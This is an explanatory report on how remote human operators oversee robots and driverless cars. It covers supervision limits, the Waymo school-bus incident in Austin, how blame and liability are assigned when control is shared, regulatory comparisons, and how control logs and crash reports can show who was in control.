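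People also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor may therefore miss a larger share of a robot's errors as the robot becomes more reliable. The total number of missed errors can still fall. In 10,000 images, the volunteers' error rates would mean 350 missed tools if half of the images contained one, and 30 if only 1% did. But the supervisor contributes less to that improvement than a company might assume.

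People supervising a machine can see a hazard and still fail to prevent a crash. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one of them hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

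Software can request help when it needs it, as Waymo's does, so that nobody has to watch it constantly. The person who responds then has to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. The median was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. A 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over, so a person can take over a machine well before they control it properly.

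These drivers were sitting in the vehicle, whereas a remote operator may take over without having seen the previous minute and with no sense of touch. But a stationary shop robot can wait, so an operator who takes 40 seconds to get used to the controls does little harm. Results from driving are a better guide to why operators make mistakes than to how long they will need with a different machine.

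The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation usually takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hard ones. Operators then get less routine practice and need their skills mainly when something has gone wrong.

### What one person can oversee

The number of machines one person can help depends on how long each runs between problems and how long each problem takes to fix. Robotics researchers call the resulting limit "fan-out":

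fan-out = (time running alone + time being helped) ÷ time being helped

If each shop robot places 1,000 drinks a day and needs help with 4% of them, it has 40 problems a day, or one every 36 minutes. For one person to look after 50 such robots, the average repair can take no more than 36 minutes divided by 50, or about 43 seconds.

In practice, several robots may fail at once, while at other times the operator has nothing to do. If repairs average 30 seconds, and repair times and the gaps between problems both vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 70 seconds before the operator starts. A second operator on the same queue would shorten the wait considerably.

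A company may describe both watching robots continuously and answering their requests for help as human oversight. One operator can answer requests from 50 robots, provided the robots can wait safely. If the same operator had to watch them all, each robot would get only 72 seconds of attention an hour, even with no repairs to do. If a robot dropped a glass without registering a problem, the operator would have about a 2% chance of looking at that robot when it happened, and would still be too late to catch the glass.

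A claim that a person oversees a robot means little without the number of robots per person, the usual response time and what the robot does while it waits. A company could also measure how often its operators notice problems. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners spot them, which also gives screeners more frequent exposure to what look like weapons. A robot company could similarly insert recorded failures into its operators' video feeds, as long as the operators' commands during the test did not reach a real robot.

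## Who answers for harm when control was shared

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car's software sent Waymo's remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, according to the NTSB, and there was no crash.

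### What each party contributed

The car stopped before anyone advised it to, so its software had presumably detected a bus, or at least something worth stopping for. The question suggests, but does not prove, that the software's reading of the signals was uncertain. NTSB has not published what the software had detected.

The question was badly worded because it combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. "Are the stop arms out?" would have been harder to misread and closer to the information the car needed.

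The NTSB has not described what the worker looked at on the video feed, or for how long. A quick glance could mislead someone because a flashing light is dark part of the time, but an extended stop arm stays in place. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also raised the possibility that the worker had no US driving licence, or that a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither seems likely. The Waymo staff who need only a local licence work abroad. The delay from the company's US centres is normally a fraction of a second, and the bus had been standing there long enough for four drivers to pass it.

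Finally, the software acted on the worker's "No" while the stop arms were in front of its cameras. It may have had no confident reading of the signals to compare with that answer, or it may have had one and given the answer more weight. These two faults would need different repairs.

Lawyers often test whether something caused an event by asking whether the event would have happened without it. If the worker had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. It would probably also have waited if the software had required a second opinion before driving past something it had stopped for. The worker's answer and the software's design both pass this test, and the wording of the question may too. Calling the event only "human error" or only "software error" is therefore incomplete, because a person looked at the bus and gave the wrong answer, and the design let that one answer set the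 car moving.

Waymo attributed its earlier school bus violations to software alone in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

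NTSB's account of that incident is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA began a review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). It is unknown how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker's answer.

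### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. He called this a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that no programmer wrote, so its makers cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
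3. The person using the machine cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough either.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So for some harms there is nobody to blame.

Shared control seems to strengthen the argument. The engineers who built Waymo's software did not know what the worker in Novi would answer. The worker had no brake pedal and may not have known exactly how the car would respond to a "No". Each had some of the knowledge and control, but arguably neither had enough to answer for any harm.

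The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can be to blame for a risk without predicting the exact event. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they could not know which child it would bite. By January, Waymo had known for months that its cars sometimes passed school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to the company on 24 November 2025, brought up a request from Austin's schools for Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. The schools had documented 19 violations, but according to Koopman, Waymo refused the request. It therefore knew about the risk and had a simple way to remove most of it.

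Waymo had also divided control so that the worker and the software each had only part of it. Its staff decided, or could have decided, what the worker was asked and could see, what the car did with each answer, and whether a second person had to agree. Together, these points are a convincing reply to Matthias in the Austin case.

But a company's knowledge is spread across many people. Whoever worded the question may not have known about the citations, and whoever kept the cars running at school times may never have seen the question. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. It is not much of an obstacle to fining Waymo or restricting its permit, but it is a serious one for anyone who thinks a particular person should feel guilty or go to prison.

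The reply is also weaker for the first failure of its kind. Waymo's first known violation from the 2025 software fault happened on 22 September, when the company had much less warning. A careful robot maker could likewise test its machine on thousands of glasses and still have one break in a way no test had revealed. There may then be nobody to blame, but someone can still owe the owner a new glass.

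Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that companies should prevent the gap. Part of their test for "meaningful human control" is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A company could meet that condition by naming someone who approves both the software and the remote workers' procedures. That person would need the authority to stop the service, or they would only be there to take the blame.

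### Blaming the nearest person, or the software

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention centred on the operators' and pilots' mistakes.

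In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path, that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs correcting, and she alone faced criminal charges.

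Hidden remote access makes this kind of blame easier. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system with faults that could create false shortfalls. In 2019, the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the branch knowing. The Post Office had long denied this. Courts in England normally presumed that a computer was working properly, so the people running the branches had to explain shortfalls that might not have been real.

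Companies can also protect people by blaming the software. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators that the car is "always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks", according to a news story reproduced by the Oregon Legislature. His statement may be accurate under SAE's definitions, and it gives remote workers some protection from being treated as careless drivers. It also draws attention away from the managers who decide how many workers to hire and how to train them.

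In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate.

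### Making the company pay whoever acted

Moffatt did not have to prove whether software or a person had written the reply, and he could have made much the same claim if an employee had written it. The small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that other judges may well follow it.

The legal basis for the claim would have been slightly different if the author had been human. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This normally does not cover independent contractors. Negligence requires an injured person to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

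| Type of claim | What an injured person must show | If nobody can tell who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee was careless at work and caused the harm | Likely to fail without other evidence of a careless employee |
| The company's own negligence | The company designed or ran the service carelessly | Can succeed if the carelessness affected both parties |
| Product liability | The product was defective and caused the harm | Depends partly on whether the remote service counts as part of the product |

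American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L. Suppose a second worker could check each answer about a school bus for 10 cents. With invented figures, say that this would prevent one illegal pass in every 1,000 questions, that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, and that the loss is then $10 million. The check avoids an expected loss of

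$10,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10,000) = $1

per question, ten times what it costs. The company would be negligent to leave it out, whether or not the first worker had also been careless.

A simpler proposal is to make the company liable whether its software or a contractor made the mistake. The owner of the broken glass would then need to show only that the company's robot broke it. A company that had to pay only for its software's mistakes could save money by giving contractors the risky decisions, or by keeping records too vague to show who made them. The proposed rule would also remove that incentive.

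Courts have reached similar results in cases without machines. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court let him proceed against all of them and left them to explain what had happened. Four years later, in *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The case for such a rule is stronger when one company employs the operator and runs the policy, because no innocent second defendant risks paying for the other's mistake.

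The proposal is harder to apply when several companies are involved. In the Tokyo shops described earlier, Telexistence supplies the robots, Astro Robotics supplies the operators, and a retail chain runs the shop. Britain has dealt with a similar problem in cars through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer first compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to wait for the dispute over who acted to be settled.

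The owner may also have been in control, as 1X allows with NEO. If an owner steers NEO's hand into a guest's glass, it would be unfair to hold 1X responsible merely because it sometimes controls the robot. 1X would still need a record of who was steering to defend itself. Requiring that proof from 1X seems reasonable, since it designs the log and the guest has no access to it.

Compensation also does not address dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. No child on East Oltorf Street was injured, so even the strictest liability rule would not have made Waymo pay for what happened that morning. Police and regulators have to deal with such cases.

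### What still depends on who acted

Police can ticket a company without anyone establishing who made the driving decision. Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when judging whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. Education Week (2026) reports that police in Austin and Atlanta cited Waymo over school buses. But licences belong to individuals, so a regulator that wants to remove a bad remote driver has to know which person drove and whether the mistake was theirs.

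Serious criminal charges usually depend on what someone knew or intended. If the car in Austin had killed a child, prosecutors considering charging the worker would have needed to know whether the stop arms were clearly visible on the worker's screen. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, recommended that remote drivers should not be criminally liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. The company running the service would face penalties for those problems instead. Applying that rule requires a record of the connection and the screen as well as the driver's commands.

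An employer deciding whether to discipline a worker can consider whether other competent people would have made the same mistake in the same position. The psychologist James Reason and others call this the substitution test. Waymo could show the Austin recording and question to 100 of its workers. If 2 answered "No", the company would have good reason to look at how the original worker had answered. If 30 did, punishing that worker would be unfair and would leave the next car just as likely to pass a bus. The test works only if the company has kept a record of what the worker saw.

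Contractors abroad are harder to hold responsible. A shopper in Tokyo hurt by a robot could sue a company in Japan, but would struggle to make an operator in Manila give evidence. The contract between the companies may decide who finally pays, and the shopper would probably never see it. A regulator can order a company to stop using a foreign worker but cannot suspend a driving licence that another country issued.

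Engineers also need to know who acted to fix the right thing. Waymo's 2025 update stopped its cars from driving past a school bus just to avoid blocking it, but it would not necessarily prevent a car from leaving because a worker had answered "No". Retraining workers would not have fixed the earlier fault, which could happen without any human mistake. NHTSA's new review includes the causes of the incidents after the update. If the agency treated them all as one software defect, it could miss a problem with the questions workers are asked, their screens or their training.

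### How the rules compare

| Rules | Who answers for the machine | Main requirements for remote people | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's April 2026 regulations | Manufacturer | Training and a driving licence, which can be foreign | Adopted, with phased start dates |
| California SB 1246 | Company operating the vehicles | US location, California licence, one worker for every three passenger cars | In Senate committees in April 2026; later fate unclear |
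| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised company and, with no one in charge on board, a licensed operator | Left to the licensing rules | Passed; full start planned for the second half of 2027 |
| German road traffic law, as amended in 2021 | The vehicle's keeper, without proof of fault | A technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, without proof of fault | None | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

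Under new California rules, from July 2026 an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket. The company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car could have injured someone. The DMV described this as allowing police to cite the companies. But according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the notice has no set penalty and the police need not send the DMV a copy. The department therefore relies on each company to report its own violations.

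An officer must confirm on the notice that the autonomous technology was engaged. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the January 2026 draft of the rules, limits the notices to violations in autonomous mode, when the driving system is performing the driving task. A car stays in autonomous mode even if a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer, so the manufacturer would receive the notice. If a remote driver had been steering, the car would presumably not have been in autonomous mode, but an officer at the roadside could not see the difference. The Assembly's list of what a notice must contain also omits whether a remote person was involved.

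Remote assistants in California must have training and a valid driving licence. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no points for negligent driving. The DMV told the Assembly that it accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. Under the old rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also reduce a company's fleet or restrict where and when the company operates.

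Koopman would go further and give companies something like human drivers' penalty points. He argues that a person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. By his rough calculation, Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo maintained that its cars did better. A points system would have the advantage of not depending on who had acted, but it would have to account for distance driven, because a fleet of 3,000 cars will collect more points than one careful driver even if each car is safer.

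SB 1246 focuses on the remote workers. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) estimates that Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty for a national fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 40. The bill would require one for every three, which is 1,000 for a fleet that size. The committee cites research that favoured one person for every five to seven vehicles, but the people in that study were monitoring simulated cars, whereas Waymo's staff only answer requests. The bill's ratio therefore looks too strict for that kind of work, even if 70 people are too few during a power failure. Violations would bring civil penalties but would not be crimes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

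The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey promised a federal bill on remote staff's location and qualifications, reporting, and connection delays, but had not introduced it when the office published its findings. A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require remote staff for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Location rules may help with privacy and with calling witnesses, but they would not have prevented the Austin incident, in which the worker was in Michigan.

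The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. An authorised company answers for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator, which can be the same company, must oversee the journey and respond to problems. Either commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds what the regulator requires, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. A remote worker who answers an occasional question would probably not change that status, but one who is ready to brake would, so the authorities would still need to establish what the remote worker was doing.

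German law is the most specific about the handoff. The car must propose possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. Waymo describes this check as a feature of its software, but German law requires it. The keeper of the car, usually the company that runs it, must pay for injuries up to a limit, even without proof of fault, and its insurance must also cover the supervisor. The keeper must also store data about approved manoeuvres, outside commands and delays in the connection. These rules might not have stopped the car in Austin, because software that has misread a school bus may not recognise that passing it is dangerous.

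The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers more than cars. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injuries, damage to private property and some losses of data. The directive removes the old €500 minimum for property damage.

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under the new directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court must then presume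 it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule that helped convict people in the Horizon cases was nearly the opposite, because it presumed that the computer was working correctly.

The directive does not make clear whether a remote operator's mistake is a defect. It counts some digital services as components of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without them. A robot's remote support service might qualify, but courts have yet to decide whether the service includes the judgement of the person providing it. If a defect and an outsider's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim and can try to recover the money from others.

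Suppose the owner of the broken glass bought the robot in France in 2027, and the maker refused a court's order to hand over its log. The court would presume a defect, and the maker would have to show that something else broke the glass. If the maker produced evidence that its employee had steered the robot's hand, it might defeat the product claim, but it would also give the owner evidence for a vicarious liability claim.

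## Logs and crash reports that show who was in control

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not drive forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator took over a robotaxi in the city and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The public did not learn that remote operators had been driving until May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the written accounts in its federal crash reports.

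### What Tesla's crash reports record

That same month, a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end road in Houston and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported the driver or operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", a label it had not used in any of its other 21 robotaxi reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. A tracking website's copy of the federal record, *Report 13781-15395* (2026), also lists the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged".

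Both entries can be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to file these reports, counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on. At 8 mph, a car covers about 107 metres in 30 seconds, so a remote operator could drive that far and hit a fence, and the software would still count as engaged.

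The operator label is just as imprecise. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines a remote operator as someone outside the vehicle who is capable of providing remote driving, fallback or assistance. That would cover a worker who only answered a question. Electrek took the label to mean that Tesla had told the government a remote person was driving, which goes further than the definition. Tesla's written account is better evidence. Tesla wrote that the "remote assistance operator continued to recover the vehicle" and "made contact" with the stump. The most natural reading is that the operator was steering, although "assistance" is the industry's word for giving advice.

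Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counted two more cases by mid-October, for a total of five. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, still counted five on 24 November, out of 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025. Tesla listed its system as "verified engaged" in all five but did not mark a remote operator in two, so a search of the operator field alone would have found only three. The two were presumably the fence and barricade crashes, since Electrek found no remote label before Houston. Both cars had a safety monitor on board, and NHTSA's 2025 definitions include a value for having both an in-vehicle and a remote operator.

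Because the database contains only crashes, Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in it ended in a collision does not show how often takeovers lead to crashes. Five crashes would be a rate of 1% if Tesla's operators had taken over 500 times, but 0.01% if they had taken over 50,000 times. Motorhead more usefully compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports include none that describes a remote operator driving at the time. This fits those companies' statements that their staff do not drive, but it does not rule out crashes in which a worker's advice played a part.

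The form has no field for advice or for who was setting the car's speed and direction at impact. Companies can explain both in the written account, but they may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports objected to this in 2026 because the account can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. Reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems also still contain redactions. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from such records.

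NHTSA publishes the entries as companies submit them, and warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that early reports may be incomplete. In its report on a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" behind a reversing SUV, but entered the car's movement as "Backing".

Some events never reach the database. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the order did not require a report. The order's wording may also exempt a crash in which a remote operator drives into a fence after the software has been fully off for 31 seconds. Two extra fields would fix much of this. One would record who was controlling steering and speed at impact, and the other would record how many seconds earlier a remote person had last sent the car any input.

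### What a control log must hold

A crash report is a summary written after the crash. To establish who determined an action, an investigator needs the underlying control log, and that log needs to record more than when an operator connected and disconnected.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, from synchronised clocks | The order of events at the machine and at the operator's desk |
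| Control mode, and the cause of each change | Whose commands the machine was set to follow |
| Operator's pseudonym | Whether one person was involved throughout, and whom to interview |
| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the hazard was visible, and how old the picture was |
| Operator's inputs, with the wording of any question | What the person asked for or answered |
| Action the software proposed | What the software would have done next by itself |
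| Action the machine carried out | How the inputs and any safety limits combined |
| Software version | Which policy to test afterwards |
| Connection quality | Whether delay or lost data changed the input |

The software's proposal is the hardest of these to obtain. A robot doesn't need to run its policy while an operator has direct control, so the maker has to keep the policy running in the background to find out what it would have done. Even then, the proposal can be compared with the operator's command only for a moment, because once the operator has moved the arm somewhere the policy would not have gone, the policy's later proposals respond to a situation the operator created.

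For remote assistance, the worker's input is an answer, and the proposed action is the software's leading option before that answer arrives. In the Austin school bus case, such a log would show whether the software had a high-confidence reading of the stop arms before the worker answered "No".

The software version matters because companies retrain their policies. If engineers test this month's policy on last month's accident, it may behave correctly even if the version running at the time did not.

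### The broken glass, line by line

Suppose the home robot that broke the wine glass was blending two inputs, giving each equal weight. The glass breaks if the hand squeezes it with more than 10 newtons (N) of force. Here is the robot's log.

| Line | Robot's clock | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:42:03.40 | Policy version 8.2 requests help; operator P-17 connects; one-way delay 0.12 s |
| 2 | 20:42:05.10 | Mode changes to blended; operator's weight α = 0.5 |
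| 3 | 20:42:09.20 | P-17's screen shows the camera image from 20:42:09.08 |
| 4 | 20:42:09.60 | Grip requested: operator 6 N, policy 18 N |
| 5 | 20:42:09.62 | Grip applied: 12 N |
| 6 | 20:42:09.71 | Resistance drops suddenly |

The applied grip is the weighted average of the two requests:

0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 6 = 12 N

The operator's commands alone would have held the glass safely, while the policy's alone would have crushed it harder than the robot did. P-17 was therefore making the accident less likely, even though the picture P-17 saw was half a second old by the time the command took effect. The owner knows only that someone was connected and might well have blamed the operator.

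Without line 4, the log would still show that the two requests added up to 24 N, but an operator request of 18 N and a policy request of 6 N would have produced the same 12 N and reversed the finding. Nothing in the other five lines favours one version over the other. Engineers might recover the policy's request by running version 8.2 again on the sensor data from that moment, but only if the company kept the data and the software gives the same output each time.

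If only one of the two numbers were missing, a reader could calculate it from the other number, the weight and the applied grip. If line 2 were missing, a reader could calculate the weight in the same way. But a log that a company keeps for staffing or billing would probably contain only connections and mode changes. It would have lines 1 and 2 and prove that P-17 was there, which is the fact most likely to mislead.

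### How an honest log can mislead

Log entries from different devices can appear in the wrong order if the devices' clocks disagree. Suppose the operator had full control and released it at about the moment the hand closed. The operator's computer recorded the release at 9.50 seconds past 20:42, and the robot recorded the grip at 9.60. It looks as though the policy closed the hand. But if the computer's clock was 0.2 seconds slow, the release came at 9.70, and the operator closed the hand.

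When two events are timed by two clocks, their order is certain only if the gap between them is larger than the clocks' combined error. As a simple precaution, the robot can number every message from the operator and record when it arrived by the robot's own clock. Arrival time is also the time that matters, because a command has no effect until it reaches the robot.

A log can record the control mode accurately and still mislead. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. The timing doesn't prove an attempt to shift blame, because the software may disengage when it finally detects something it cannot handle. But a log that showed only the mode at impact would record the human driver as in control, even though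 the driver had no time to act.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the 30-second rule as an allowance for the time a handoff takes and for confusion about which mode a car is in. The rule works well for deciding which crashes a company must report, because switching the software off at the last moment does not remove a crash from the data, but it is a poor guide to who was driving, as the Houston report demonstrates. A log that keeps the whole minute before a crash, including every change of mode and its cause, avoids both missing these crashes and misstating who was driving.

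### Missing records and how to expose them

Companies also decide what data to keep and what to report. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and later that year it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

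In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not find data that the car had recorded around the collision. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert working for the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding anything. If the computer had been destroyed, the victims' side would not have had this evidence.

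Engineers can make later changes to a log detectable by chaining its entries. They use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint after entry i. If someone at the company swapped the two numbers in line 4 a week later, the fingerprints for lines 4, 5 and 6 would all stop matching.

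Someone who alters an entry could also recalculate the fingerprints for the rest of the log, so the chain is of little use unless an outsider holds a copy of the original fingerprints. The robot might send its latest fingerprint once a minute to an insurer or a testing body. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints would total about 46 kilobytes a day, less than a small photograph, and would reveal nothing about the dining room. Digital signatures can help show which device wrote an entry, provided the company's staff cannot access the device's signing key.

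None of this guarantees that an entry is true, since a robot that recorded the wrong mode would still produce a flawless chain. Fingerprints also cannot restore a deleted log, though they would prove that it had existed. A fixed retention period deals with deletion, and should be longer than people usually take to complain. For the most serious accidents, an outside body would need to hold an encrypted copy of the log itself.

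NHTSA has decided against requiring such measures for now. When it consulted on renewing its order in 2026, some commenters asked for independent verification of the reports. The agency replied that "cryptographic audit ledgers" were a design standard, which it could not impose through a reporting order, that checking reports would delay them, and that it can already open an investigation and demand more information. The concern about delay is fair, since companies have five days to report a serious crash. But a duty to preserve the log would not delay reports, and an investigation that begins months later depends on that log. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a natural time to add this duty.

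### What existing rules require

| Rule or proposal | What it requires about control | How long records last | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A report giving operator type and whether a system was engaged | Sets no period for logs | Does not ask who was in control at impact |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Time-stamped changes between the system and the driver | Until newer data overwrite them | Assumes that the driver is in the car |
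| EU AI Act | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems | At least six months | Mostly leaves the contents open |
| German road traffic law | Approved manoeuvres, outside commands and connection delays | Depends on the purpose | Covers only vehicles |
| Ethical black box | Continuous record of a robot's sensors and internal state | No fixed period | Voluntary |

The federal order applies to 106 companies and runs until April 2028 unless NHTSA replaces it. In a draft comment, AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, described it as the only current mandatory source of timely incident data. The order covers minor accidents too. The collision with the stump was reportable however small the damage, because no other vehicle was involved. A company that fails to report truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. California has adopted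 much the same form. The California DMV's template has separate columns for operator type and engagement status, so state officials will have the same difficulty telling a remote driver from a remote adviser.

UN Regulation No. 157 comes closer to requiring a control log. Since 2021 it has governed systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Countries in Europe and Asia apply it, but the United States does not. The car must record when the system switches on or off and why, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Time stamps need to be accurate only to within one second, although the record must preserve the order of events that share a stamp. This is precise enough to show whether a driver had ten seconds' warning or none, but far too coarse for the broken glass, where everything that mattered happened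 in about half a second. The regulation also does not require the car to record the commands themselves. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which also covers data storage.

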